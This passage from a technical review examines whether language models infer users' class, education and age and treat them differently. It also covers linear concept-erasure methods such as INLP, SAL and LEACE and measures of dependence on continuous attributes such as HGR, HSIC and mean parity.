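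Kimi scored slightly below the majority guess on age (50.5 against 52.8) and never placed anyone in the group aged 55 and over. It beat the majority guess on gender (58.6 against 49.8) and on whether the user was a native English speaker (70.4 against 58.9). The researchers switched off its reasoning mode and asked for seven attributes at once, so a more careful attempt might do better.

They also trained probes on the representations of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on people whose conversations they had not used in training. In some later layers, the probes generally beat both random and majority guessing, but not by much. The best macro-averaged F1 was about 40 with all groups included and about 70 when the probe separated only two groups of equal size, where random guessing would give 50. For education in PRISM, the two groups were people with secondary schooling or less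 and people with graduate or professional degrees. Even with everyone in between left out, education scored lower than English proficiency, which had the top scores.

### How both results can hold

When a simulated user in the 2025 study stated no class, the model's guess could not be right or wrong, so a shift towards "high" showed only that the model associates certain hobbies with money. The 2026 study compared models' guesses with what real people had reported. A model can have a strong stereotype about golfers and still be bad at guessing people's class, because most people never mention golf and some golfers are poor.

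The artificial conversations also contained far more clues. Six requests in a row pointed to the same group, whereas a real conversation about a haircut may contain no clues. This probably also helps explain why TalkTuner's probes could predict users' attributes accurately, since a language model had written the conversations to suit particular kinds of user.

Comparing a classifier with the majority guess can also miss weak information. Suppose 60% of users have a degree, and graduates are three-quarters as likely as other people to mention a certain topic. Someone who mentions it then has a 53% chance of having a degree, which is lower than 60% but still makes "degree" the best guess. A classifier that uses this evidence perfectly will therefore be right no more often than one that ignores it. The probes' modest success and the results for college essays both suggest that real text contains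 many clues of about this strength.

These differences affect how to test an eraser. A probe for education may do so badly on real conversations before erasure that any eraser seems to succeed. Artificial conversations contain plenty to remove, but much of it is stereotypes and statements such as "I am a person with low income", which real users seldom make.

### Topic as a proxy

If models can barely detect who is writing, differences in their advice must have another cause. The 2026 study added questions to the conversations, 50 each on benefits, medicine, law, politics and salaries, and tested Gemma, Llama and a newer model, Qwen3.6 27B. Even in the domain with the largest group differences, the two most distant groups received different answers to at most 2.5 of the 50 questions.

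Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to predict the advice from users' demographics, the topic of conversation, and measures of emotion, politeness, readability and style. Together, these features accounted for 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations in the Community Alignment Dataset, and topics were the strongest predictors. Topic also made more difference than group when they compared pairs of PRISM users. Gemma's salary recommendations differed on average by $1,494 between users from the same group who discussed the same topic, by $1,508 between users from different groups, and by $1,678 between users who discussed different topics.

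Most participants in the Community Alignment Dataset were given their opening prompt, so its topic can't have reflected much about them. This makes it more likely that the topic itself changes the advice. But in PRISM, where people could choose their topics, more educated people talked more about travel and managing relationships, and people who had stopped after secondary school talked more about pets.

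Group differences in advice were also more common in PRISM: for the attributes that both datasets record, 48% of comparisons were statistically significant, against 28% in the Community Alignment Dataset. One would expect this if people's choice of topic produces part of the gap between groups, but PRISM's participants also came from many more countries.

Topic probably explains only part of the gap. Adding it to the regressions typically reduced the influence of the demographic features by about 14%. But PRISM has only 22 topic categories, which cover 70% of the conversations, so a finer classification might explain more. Some of the effects are also hard to explain. For example, people who had been talking about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor.

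An instruction to be fair helped only with political questions. The researchers told Llama and Qwen to consider possible biases based on the user's characteristics and to avoid favouring any group. The number of significant group differences fell from 13 to 1 for political questions but stayed at 10 for benefits and 12 for salaries. The average salary gap between the most distant groups went from $337 to $339. If salary recommendations change because of the topic, telling the model to disregard who the user is may not address the cause.

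### When the prompt states a person's class

Effects can be much larger when the prompt states a person's status. *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of mathematics and science problems using 100 invented student profiles for India and 100 for the United States. Each profile combined income with details such as college, gender, disability, and caste or race. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5-32B and GPT-OSS 20B had to choose a suitable difficulty level for each student and, in a separate task, write an explanation. The researchers scored the explanations with standard readability formulas, which estimate the school grade needed to follow a text.

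All four models gave low-income students simpler material. The income effects ranged from 0.21 to 0.81 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The largest effect was in the difficulty levels Qwen chose for Indian students. In written explanations, the gap was often about half a school grade. On problems from India's engineering entrance exam, for example, GPT-4o-mini's explanations averaged grade level 11.2 for high-income American students and 10.6 for low-income ones.

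Combining disadvantages widened the gap. GPT-4o-mini's explanations for high-income students at the elite Indian Institutes of Technology were 1.15 grade levels more complex than those for low-income students at state colleges. With all attributes combined, explanations for the most and least privileged profiles differed by 2.55 grade levels.

The stated caste category made no significant difference in most conditions, but income, type of college and whether the student had attended an English-language school made a difference. All three are related to caste in India. Removing caste from these models' representations would probably have changed little, because the models responded to its correlates.

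Simpler wording is not necessarily worse teaching. Gupta and colleagues print two explanations of the same circuit problem by Qwen, one at grade 18.7 for a privileged student and one at grade 8.4 for a disabled, low-income student from a rural area. Both find the voltage across the capacitor by simple subtraction, which doesn't work for alternating current. But the simpler explanation uses so much of its limited length on basic concepts that it ends before reaching the answer, while the other reaches the correct angle.

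In college admissions, models favoured poorer applicants instead. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) used 30,000 artificial applicants whose test scores, grades and activities were related to family income much as they are in reality. Qwen2 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 accepted or rejected them on behalf of 60 American colleges. Llama rejected nearly everyone when it had to answer in a single word, so the main results come from the other three.

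When the prompt gave only a college's general selectivity, the odds of admission were 1.86 to 5.87 times as high for applicants who qualified for a fee waiver, which is available to low-income families, as for other applicants with similar academic records. If an applicant without a waiver had a 20% chance of admission, a similar applicant with one would have a 32% to 59% chance. Being the first in the family to attend college also helped. Among applicants with the best academic records, Gemma admitted 27% of the poorest fifth to the most selective colleges, more than four times its rate for the richest fifth.

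Less direct signs of status had the opposite effect. Living in a richer postal area raised the odds of admission by 3% to 8% for each fifth of the income scale, and attending a private school also helped slightly. A fee waiver therefore made admission more likely while a poor neighbourhood made it less likely, even though both suggest a low income.

In Nghiem and colleagues' regressions, fee waivers and first-generation status generally had smaller effects when the models were asked to explain their decisions, though the effects mostly kept their direction. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that asking for explanations strengthens the preference for poorer applicants. The models' explanations mentioned first-generation status in 67% of cases and fee waivers in 44%, but the postal area in only 5%.

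The tutoring and admissions results are compatible if models treat low income differently in each task. A tutoring model may treat it as a sign that a student needs simpler material, while an admissions model may treat it as an obstacle that makes the same grades more impressive. Steering a model to treat everyone as "high status" could therefore get poor students fuller explanations when it tutors them, but make a poor applicant lose a college place when it judges admissions.

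The models in both audits date from 2024 and 2025 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the sizes of these effects may have changed. In the 2026 study of real conversations, Qwen3.6 showed significant group differences in 42 of 80 comparisons, while Llama and Gemma showed them in 33 each. Qwen3.6 was the newest and largest of the three models that gave advice, but this is only a limited comparison between older and newer models.

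## Linear erasure with more than two values

A linear eraser removes an attribute from a representation with a single matrix multiplication, and the attribute can have any number of levels. To fit one, an engineer has to encode education, class or age as numbers, and the encoding determines what the eraser removes.

### From many projections to one

In 2016, researchers tried to remove gender from word embeddings, the vectors for single words, by deleting the direction from "she" to "he". In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) instead learned the directions from data. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and deletes the directions the classifier uses. It repeats both steps on what remains until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common group. On strongly gendered words, ten rounds reduced a linear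 classifier's accuracy from 100% to 54.4%, whereas deleting ten hand-picked directions reduced it only to 80.7%.

INLP accepts labels with several categories, and a regression can replace the classifier if the attribute is continuous. But it removes a lot of information. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to hide gender in biographies encoded by BERT, an early language model, and accuracy at predicting people's professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) fixes the number of directions in advance and trains a classifier and a projection against each other. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one projection, along the difference between two groups' averages, hides gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and that the other effects of those rounds came from losing dimensions.

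Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, found a similar shortcut for labels that consist of several numbers. Their method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), computes the covariance between every coordinate of the representation and every number in the label. It then uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into ranked directions, to find and delete the directions that vary most with the label. SAL took less than half a second on tasks that took INLP between 50 seconds and 100 minutes.

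### How LEACE works

*LEACE* starts from the same covariances. Write X for the representation and Z for the label, which may be one number or several. The covariance between a coordinate of X and a number in Z is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is zero when there is no linear trend between them. These covariances form a matrix, Σ_XZ, with a row for each coordinate and a column for each number in the label. The aim is to make every entry zero:

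Cov(X, Z) = 0

A linear eraser multiplies X by some matrix P and adds a constant b. The covariance afterwards is Cov(PX + b, Z) = P Σ_XZ, so the eraser works exactly when P turns every column of Σ_XZ into zeros. Many matrices do this, including the one that deletes everything. LEACE is the one that changes the representation least, measured by average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ Π W (x − average of X)

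The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. After subtracting the average, W whitens the representation, which means rescaling and mixing its coordinates until they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one. Π then projects onto the column space of WΣ_XZ, which keeps only the part of the whitened representation that is correlated with the label. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the eraser subtracts the result from the original x. If the label is a single number, this amounts to making the best linear prediction of the label from x, then moving x along Σ_XZ just far enough to cancel that prediction.

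Whitening matters because the coordinates of a representation are usually correlated. In an example from *LEACE*, the first coordinate is +1 or −1 at random, the attribute is independently +1 or −1, and the second coordinate is their sum. Only the second coordinate covaries with the attribute. An eraser without whitening, such as SAL, sets it to zero, which changes the representation by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first coordinate, for an average squared distance of 1. Both remove the attribute, but LEACE keeps the part of the second coordinate that is independent of the attribute.

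LEACE needs labels only while someone fits it. If everyone's true label is also available afterwards, an even smaller edit is possible. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a post by the research group that developed LEACE, derives it as a regression in reverse:

x′ = x − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (z − average of Z)

Here Σ_ZZ contains the covariances among the numbers in the label. The formula predicts each coordinate from the person's label and keeps only the residual, the part the prediction misses. For age in years, it takes each coordinate's slope on age, multiplies it by the person's age minus the average age, and subtracts the result from that coordinate. For two groups of equal size, it moves each group halfway towards the other's average.

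This smaller edit can expose the attribute it is meant to remove. Suppose there are equal numbers of graduates and non-graduates, and a coordinate is 1 for 60% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates, and 0 for the rest. Guessing from this coordinate whether someone has a degree would be right 60% of the time. The edit lowers every graduate's value by 0.1 and raises everyone else's by 0.1, so that both averages are 0.5. But graduates now have values of −0.1 or 0.9 and non-graduates 0.1 or 1.1, so the coordinate identifies everyone's group with certainty. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that neural networks trained on the edited data often extracted the attribute better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE cannot add information in this way because it never uses the person's label.

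### What the guarantee covers

*LEACE* proves its full guarantee only for categories. The label must have one indicator per level, which is 1 for people at that level and 0 for everyone else, and every level must occur. If all covariances are then zero, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. This holds for every convex loss function, meaning one where averaging two predictions never gives a higher loss than the average of their two losses. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, which most classifiers minimize. The guarantee doesn't cover the share of wrong answers, because it isn't convex.

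The proof assumes a convex loss, so a linear predictor's average loss within a group is at least as large as its loss on the group's average representation. If all groups have the same average, the predictor can do no better than if it saw that average for everyone, which would limit it to a constant guess.

For numerical labels, such as age in years or income in dollars, the guarantee covers only squared error. Suppose that three incomes, $20,000, $30,000 and $70,000, are equally common, and that a coordinate is 0, 3 and 1, respectively, for people with those incomes. Its covariance with income is zero, so no linear formula based on it has a smaller squared error than always guessing the mean. But for absolute error, the best constant guess is $30,000, which is off by $16,667 on average, while the linear formula $20,000 + $3,333 × coordinate is off by $15,556, so the coordinate still helps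 predict income.

Even for categories, as He and colleagues point out, a linear score can still help tell apart groups with equal averages. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0, while in the other group nine people in ten score −1 and the tenth scores 9. Both averages are 0, yet a random member of the first group outscores a random member of the second 90% of the time. They also warn that the guarantee applies to the data used to fit the eraser, not to new data. A new probe trained on the fitting data with a standard loss will fail automatically, so an auditor learns nothing from a failed probe unless the test uses people outside that data.

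### Three levels of education

Suppose an engineer codes three equally common levels of education as 0, 1 and 2. One coordinate of the representation averages 0 for people who left school early, 3 for people who stopped after secondary school, and 0 for graduates. The average product of the coordinate and the code is (0×0 + 3×1 + 0×2)/3 = 1. Each also averages 1, so their covariance is 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. Linear erasure using this code therefore leaves the coordinate unchanged, even though the coordinate distinguishes the middle group from the other two.

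Erasure by indicators, by contrast, removes the coordinate. EleutherAI shows that a coordinate's covariance with a group's indicator equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the group's average and everyone else's, where p is the group's share of the population. For the middle group this is 1/3 × 2/3 × 3 = 2/3, which is not zero. The table adds a second coordinate, whose averages rise from 0 to 1 to 2.

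| Number in the label | Covariance with the coordinate averaging 0, 3, 0 | Covariance with the coordinate averaging 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Indicator for leaving school early | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Indicator for secondary school | 2/3 | 0 |
| Indicator for a degree | −1/3 | 1/3 |

The code has one row of covariances, so it removes one direction. The indicators have three rows, but these add up to zero because everyone belongs to exactly one level, so they remove two directions. In general, indicators for k levels remove up to k − 1 directions and make all the group averages equal. For example, erasing 18 parts of speech from BERT with LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

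With a single number, the result also depends on how the levels are spaced. If the engineer codes the same three levels as 10, 12 and 16 years of schooling, the first coordinate's covariance becomes −2/3 and the second's becomes 2. The eraser then removes a mixture of the two coordinates and leaves a different mixture behind. Indicators avoid this problem. Any numbering of the levels is a weighted sum of the indicators, so if no indicator covaries with the representation, no numbering does either.

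The same reasoning applies to class. Erasing a single SES score removes one direction, which depends on the disputed weights of education, occupation and income. Erasing the three as separate numbers removes up to three directions and leaves no linear trend with any weighting of them. The lecturer and the owner of the small firm, who had the same total score, then no longer differ along those trends. Some combinations, such as a long education with a low income, may still have their own averages. Equalizing those too would require a label with a separate value for every combination. If education, occupation and income each have three levels, there are 27 combinations, and erasing them removes up to 26 directions.

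### Age as bins, polynomials or splines

Age in years has too many values to give each its own indicator unless the dataset is very large. The simplest alternative is to sort people into bins. Erasure with six ten-year bins from 20 to 79 removes up to five directions and equalizes the averages of the bins, but 20-year-olds and 29-year-olds may still differ. Bins work especially badly with the edit that uses true labels. If a coordinate equals a person's age, subtracting each bin's average gives people aged 20, 30 and 40 the same value but leaves people aged 29 and 30 far apart.

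Polynomials avoid such breaks by using age, age squared and perhaps age cubed as the label. A coordinate that has no covariance with age or age squared has no linear trend with age and no U shape that a parabola can fit. This label would therefore catch the turn of phrase that is common among the very young and the very old. But squares and cubes are most extreme at the ends of the age range, so a few very old people can strongly affect the estimates.

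A spline is a chain of short polynomial curves that join smoothly at chosen ages, called knots. A cubic spline with knots at 20, 35, 50 and 65 adds seven numbers to the label and can follow a pattern that changes quickly in youth and slowly later. After erasure with polynomials or splines, no linear probe can predict any curve made from those numbers with less squared error than a constant guess. Smooth curves can only approximate the sudden step between being under and over 65, so a linear probe may still have some success predicting whether someone is over 65.

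With enough bins or knots, linear erasure makes the average representation nearly the same at every age. The number needed depends on how the model arranges ages. If ages lie along a curve that bends through many dimensions, as the years of the twentieth century do in at least one language model, a single direction will miss most of it.

### What each extra direction costs

Linear erasure removes a whole dimension from the representation for each independent number in the label, however weakly that number is related to the representation. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an extreme case where the label is itself an embedding with as many independent numbers as the representation has dimensions. Only the zero matrix then satisfies the LEACE condition, even though the covariances are small. In a finite sample, even random numbers have some covariance with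 the representation, so adding a useless column to the label normally removes a dimension too.

Extra levels also mean that each average comes from fewer people. Splitting 1,000 people in two leaves about 500 in each group, while 50 equal bins hold 20 each. The bin averages are about five times as uncertain, so more of what the eraser removes will be chance differences, and more of the real differences will remain in new data.

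In a model with thousands of dimensions, the number of lost dimensions usually matters less than what they contain. *LEACE* reports an experiment that removed information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models. The researchers fitted the erasers from the first layer to the last, because each one changes what the later layers receive. They measured the models' prediction error in bits per byte. LLaMA 7B, a model from 2023, scored 0.69 with nothing erased. Removing parts of speech raised this to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Guessing from word frequencies alone would score 2.90.

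A model doesn't need information about the user's schooling to write grammatical sentences, so erasing education should do less damage than erasing parts of speech. But education affects vocabulary and choice of topic, and the directions that reveal it probably also encode some information about both. The benefits may be smaller as well. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove the source or language of a text from document embeddings, and the embeddings improved most where that attribute lay along one of their dominant directions. The signals of education in real conversations are weak, which suggests that education seldom lies along a dominant direction.

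### What nonlinear readers can still find

Researchers noticed early that deleting a direction can leave information about an attribute behind. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two sets of word embeddings from which others had tried to remove gender. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations before the removal and grouped them into two clusters without using gender labels. In the set with the "he"–"she" direction deleted, the clusters still matched the original gender associations of 92.5% of the words. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words correctly predicted the original associations of 88.9% of another 4,000, compared with 98.3% before the removal. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

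These experiments show that removing one chosen direction achieves little. They do not test full linear guardedness, because the embeddings may still have had linear traces of gender in other directions. INLP is the better test. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier got 49.3% of words right and clustering no longer recovered gender, but a small neural network still identified it 85% of the time. Another type of nonlinear classifier did no better than chance, so an audit's result can depend on which nonlinear classifier the auditor tries.

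LEACE also leaves information about the protected attribute behind. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a classifier predicted the attribute with 88.0% accuracy before LEACE and 84.5% after it, where guessing would give 50%. LEACE makes the groups' averages equal, but their spread can still differ. For example, if graduates' texts vary more in formality than other people's, unusually formal and unusually casual texts are both signs of a graduate, even if both groups have the same average formality.

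Whether this matters for a language model depends on how its later layers use what remains. *LEACE* argues that models mostly store features along linear directions, so removing those may be enough. But a model's layers are nonlinear, and so is its last step, which turns raw scores for possible next words into probabilities. In their 2022 work on guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues trace the leak in their four-cluster example to a step of this kind.

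Retraining can also bring back unequal treatment. In *LEACE*'s experiment with biographies, an existing classifier's success at recognizing professions differed between men and women by 0.198 on average. Erasing gender reduced this gap to 0.084 and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Retraining the classifier on the erased representations recovered some of the accuracy but raised the gap to 0.158. Better linear-style edits may still be possible, since *Discovering concept editing algorithms with LLM agents* reports that AI agents designed erasers that withstand nonlinear probes better than LEACE does with equally small edits.

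### Missing and unreliable labels

All of these methods need labels for people's education or class, which few datasets record, but they don't need them for everyone. Shao and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize positive and negative posts on Twitter, where 70% of the positive posts came from speakers of African American English. It was much more likely to recognize a positive post from one group than from the other, a gap of 0.31. SAL reduced the gap to 0.11 with dialect labels for all 100,000 posts, and to 0.12 with labels for only 5,000. INLP also closed most of the gap with 5,000 labels, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 74% to 57%, close to guessing.

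The labels in that dataset came from the demographics of users' neighbourhoods, so some were certainly wrong. If 20% of the people in each of two groups have the wrong label, and the errors are unrelated to their texts, the covariance shrinks to 60% of its true size but keeps its direction. LEACE depends only on the direction, so with unlimited data the eraser would be the same. It would also be the same for indicators of several levels, unless the errors make some levels impossible to distinguish. With limited data, an engineer in the two-group example would need nearly three times as many people for the same precision.

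Other label errors change the direction that the eraser removes. If people who left school early often claim a diploma, while graduates report their degrees correctly, the levels of a single numeric code are effectively spaced differently. Labels that a language model guesses from the text are riskier still. If the model treats every mention of golf as a sign of wealth, the eraser will remove information about golf along with whatever wealth itself contributes.

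Sometimes an organization knows how many of its users belong to each group, but not which texts each group wrote. *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (2023) presents a method for this case. The method alternates between matching labels to texts and recomputing the directions that covary most with the matched labels. Because the true matches are unknown, it could match them badly and remove the wrong information.

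Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, use no such labels. They trained classifiers to predict whether an answer is helpful, using data from four Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Many users describe themselves on their profiles, mentioning jobs, employers or degrees. The method, H-SAL, converts each description into an embedding and uses it as the label in SAL. Because this label consists of many numbers, H-SAL can remove many directions, and the researchers chose 50. In the main comparison, ordinary SAL removed fewer, and the number depended on the attribute.

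They tested the method on BERT, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and measured how much the classifiers' success differed between groups of users. The table gives averages over the three models for a few of the 20 combinations of site and attribute. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Site and attribute | Gap before | Gap after SAL | Gap after H-SAL | Accuracy before | Accuracy after SAL | Accuracy after H-SAL |
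|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, country | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 67.4 | 66.8 | 65.1 |
| Mathematics, country | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 57.1 |
| Mathematics, reputation on the site | 11.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 64.0 | 62.7 | 62.1 |
| English, engagement on the site | 9.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 63.6 | 62.2 | 61.7 |

H-SAL left a smaller gap than SAL in 13 of the 20 combinations, a larger gap in five, and an equal gap in two. Its accuracy was lower in all 20, and for countries on the mathematics site it lost about a third of the classifiers' advantage over guessing. Removing 50 random directions had little effect on either measure, so the improvement comes from which directions H-SAL removes. But the comparison does not show that self-descriptions are better labels than the attributes themselves, because H-SAL was allowed to remove many more directions.

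There is also no general guarantee that erasing the self-description erases the attribute. Shao and colleagues derive the minimum correlation between the representation and the attribute when both correlate with the description. In the most favourable case, two correlations of 0.9 with the description imply a correlation of at least 0.62 between representation and attribute, but two of 0.7 are compatible with no correlation. Education, occupation and income mostly correlate at 0.4 to 0.6, so a description that reveals one of them guarantees little about the others.

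The study did not include class, education or age, and it measured gaps in the classifiers' success rather than whether a probe could still find the attribute. Self-descriptions may well suit class, since many mention jobs and degrees. They also describe expertise, which is a legitimate reason to expect a helpful answer, and losing that information may partly explain H-SAL's lower accuracy.

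## Measuring dependence on a continuous or ordered attribute

Linear erasure aims for zero covariance, which rules out only straight-line trends. To find other links between a model's output and a person's age or income, an auditor needs a broader measure of dependence. Fairness researchers have developed several, at first for predictions rather than representations.

### Why bins are a problem

Most of this research starts from demographic parity, the requirement that a model's predictions should not depend on a protected attribute. For two groups, the usual measure is the gap between their averages:

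|average prediction in group 1 − average prediction in group 0|

For a yes-or-no prediction, this is the difference between two approval rates. Papers often consider only attributes with two values. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026), for example, lists age and socioeconomic status as protected attributes but assumes, for simplicity, that the attribute is binary.

Using this gap for age requires dividing age into bins, and *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026) points out that the boundaries of those bins are only a convention. The choice of boundaries can determine the result. Suppose a lender's applicants are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 80, and the lender's model approves 40% of those under 40, 70% of those aged 40 to 59, and 40% of those aged 60 or over.

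| Bins | Approval rates | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50; 50 and over | 50%, 50% | 0 points |
| Under 40; 40 and over | 40%, 55% | 15 points |
| Under 40; 40 to 59; 60 and over | 40%, 70%, 40% | 30 points |

Narrower bins would reveal the hump in middle age, but they hold fewer people. With 600 applicants and one bin per year of age, each bin holds ten. Even if a model approved people by coin toss, the bins' approval rates would differ from the overall rate by about 12 points on average. In the example, the true average difference is 13 points, so an auditor could hardly tell the example's model from the coin toss.

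### Correlation and rank correlation

Pearson correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient, needs no bins. It divides the covariance of the attribute A and the prediction Ŷ by their standard deviations:

ρ(A, Ŷ) = Cov(A, Ŷ) / (σ_A σ_Ŷ)

Correlation is easy to estimate from a sample, but a correlation of zero rules out only a straight-line trend. In the lender's case it is zero because the rise in approvals up to middle age cancels the fall afterwards. Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019) give a starker example in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*. If U is spread evenly between −1 and 1, it determines U² exactly, but the correlation between them is zero because U and U³ both average zero.

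*Fair Bubble Sort* measures the fairness of rankings of people with a rank correlation, Kendall's τ. For age, τ is the share of pairs in which the older person ranks higher minus the share in which the older person ranks lower. The fairness score is 1 − |τ|, so the best score is 1. With two groups, a ranking scores 1 exactly when a random member of one group is equally likely to rank above or below a random member of the other. Because τ uses only the order of the values, it suits education levels, which have no agreed spacing. But like Pearson correlation, it fails when the relationship rises and then falls, so τ would be zero if the lender ranked applicants by their chance of approval.

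### The HGR maximal correlation

Most newer measures for continuous attributes, according to *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025), aim to capture statistical dependence in general. The Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation does so by transforming both variables before correlating them. It is the highest correlation that any pair of functions f and g can produce:

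HGR(A, Ŷ) = sup over f and g of ρ(f(A), g(Ŷ))

It is zero exactly when the attribute and the prediction are independent, and it never exceeds 1. In the lender's example, the best f gives one value to everyone aged 40 to 59 and another to everyone else, and its correlation with approval is 0.28.

For categories, HGR can be calculated directly from a table of how often each pair of values occurs. Each cell is divided by the square root of the product of its row's and column's overall shares, and HGR is the second-largest singular value of the resulting matrix. For continuous variables, no calculation can try every function, so researchers use approximations. One replaces the table with smooth estimates of the probability densities, and another tries random nonlinear transformations. In 2019, Grari and colleagues trained two neural networks, one for f and one for g, to maximize the correlation.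 In tests on 500 artificial pairs of values, the other two methods did poorly on patterns that jumped or oscillated rapidly, while the networks recovered the correct value of 1 when there was no noise.

They then used the networks as opponents in training. A model learned to predict an outcome while the two networks searched for any remaining correlation with the protected attribute, and training penalized the model for any they found. The table compares these models with ordinary neural networks, using all three estimates of HGR.

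| Data and protected attribute | Model | Squared error | HGR, neural | HGR, density | HGR, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36,311 motor insurance records; driver's age | Ordinary | 0.945 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.200 |
| | Penalized | 0.971 | 0.072 | 0.058 | 0.066 |
| About 74,000 US census areas; share of women | Ordinary | 0.274 | 0.212 | 0.181 | 0.217 |
| | Penalized | 0.526 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
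| 1,994 US communities; share of an ethnic group | Ordinary | 0.384 | 0.732 | 0.525 | 0.731 |
| | Penalized | 0.781 | 0.356 | 0.097 | 0.171 |

The models predicted the cost of insurance claims, child poverty and violent crime, respectively. For insurance, the penalty removed most of the dependence on age and raised the error only slightly, but it may have nearly halved the variation the network explained. If the researchers scaled claim costs to a variance of 1, as the errors suggest, the ordinary network explained only about 5.5% of the variation and the penalized one about 2.9%.

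The estimates can be unreliable. In the last row, the density method gives 0.097 and the neural method 0.356 for the same predictions. The neural method considers only functions f and g that a network can express, so its estimate cannot exceed the true value on the data used to fit it. A low estimate may therefore only mean that training failed to find good choices of f and g.

HGR can also be high because of a very small group. If one user in a thousand is over 95 and these users always get a prediction that nobody else gets, HGR is 1, even if predictions for everyone else are unrelated to age.

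An alternative is to train a single network to predict the attribute itself. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues, 2020) shows that this is a weaker test for continuous attributes. A network that minimizes squared error learns the average age for each prediction, so it detects no dependence if that average is always the same. In the lender's example, approved and rejected applicants are both 50 years old on average. Knowing the decision doesn't improve a guess of someone's age, although approved applicants are much more likely to be middle-aged. In an audit of an eraser, even a nonlinear regression probe can likewise fail to predict age from a representation that still depends on it.

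### HSIC

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares people in pairs. A function called a kernel measures how similar two people's ages are, and a second kernel measures how similar their predictions are. If people of similar age tend to receive similar predictions, the two tables of similarities match more closely than chance would produce. For n people, the estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(K H L H)

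where K and L contain the similarities in age and in prediction, and H subtracts the row and column averages.

The meaning of an HSIC of zero depends on the kernels. The linear kernel multiplies two values together, and with linear kernels on both variables, HSIC is the squared covariance. For a representation, an HSIC of zero is then the same condition that LEACE imposes. The Gaussian kernel, a common alternative, is 1 for identical values and falls towards zero as they move apart. With Gaussian kernels on both variables, HSIC is zero in the population only if the variables are independent.

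*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2026) describes an earlier method that mixes the two, with a Gaussian kernel for the attribute and a linear one for the prediction. It can detect the lender's hump, since applicants of similar age tend to fall on the same side of the average approval rate. But it cannot detect differences in the spread of predictions, because a linear kernel captures only their averages.

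HSIC can be computed without searching for the best functions, but it has no natural scale, and a kernel that is too wide or too narrow can make real dependence look negligible. Gaussian kernels also take a lot of computation, since they require a similarity for every pair of people. With up to 66,666 training examples per dataset, Petrulionyte and colleagues would have needed a table of about 4.4 billion entries, so they used linear kernels.

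### Comparing only the averages

Generalized demographic parity (GDP) extends the gap between two groups to every age. It takes the average prediction at each age, measures how far that is from the overall average, and then averages these distances over the population:

GDP = E_A |E[Ŷ | A] − E[Ŷ]|

Generalized demographic parity (GDP) is 13 points for the lender. It is zero when the average prediction is the same at every age. Since few people in a sample have exactly the same age, researchers estimate the average prediction at age 43, for example, by giving most weight to people close to 43. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used GDP to evaluate erasure of continuous attributes.

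Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, state that a generalized demographic parity (GDP) of zero means the prediction is independent of the attribute. This is true for yes-or-no decisions, where the average determines the whole distribution, but not for predicted salaries or credit scores, which can have the same average at every age and still differ in spread.

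DPVar, the measure that Petrulionyte and colleagues use, squares the distances instead:

DPVar = Var_A(E[Ŷ | A])

DPVar is zero in the same cases as GDP, a condition called mean parity. For the lender it is 0.02, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 14 points. The usual estimator of GDP evaluates the average prediction at every point of a grid, with 18 values per attribute. Ten attributes would require about 3.6 trillion points. To estimate DPVar, the researchers instead train a second neural network to predict the model's output from the attributes. They keep updating this network as the model changes, because every change to the model also changes the averages. Avoiding the grid makes this approach attractive for class, where an engineer may want to treat education, occupation and income as three separate numbers.

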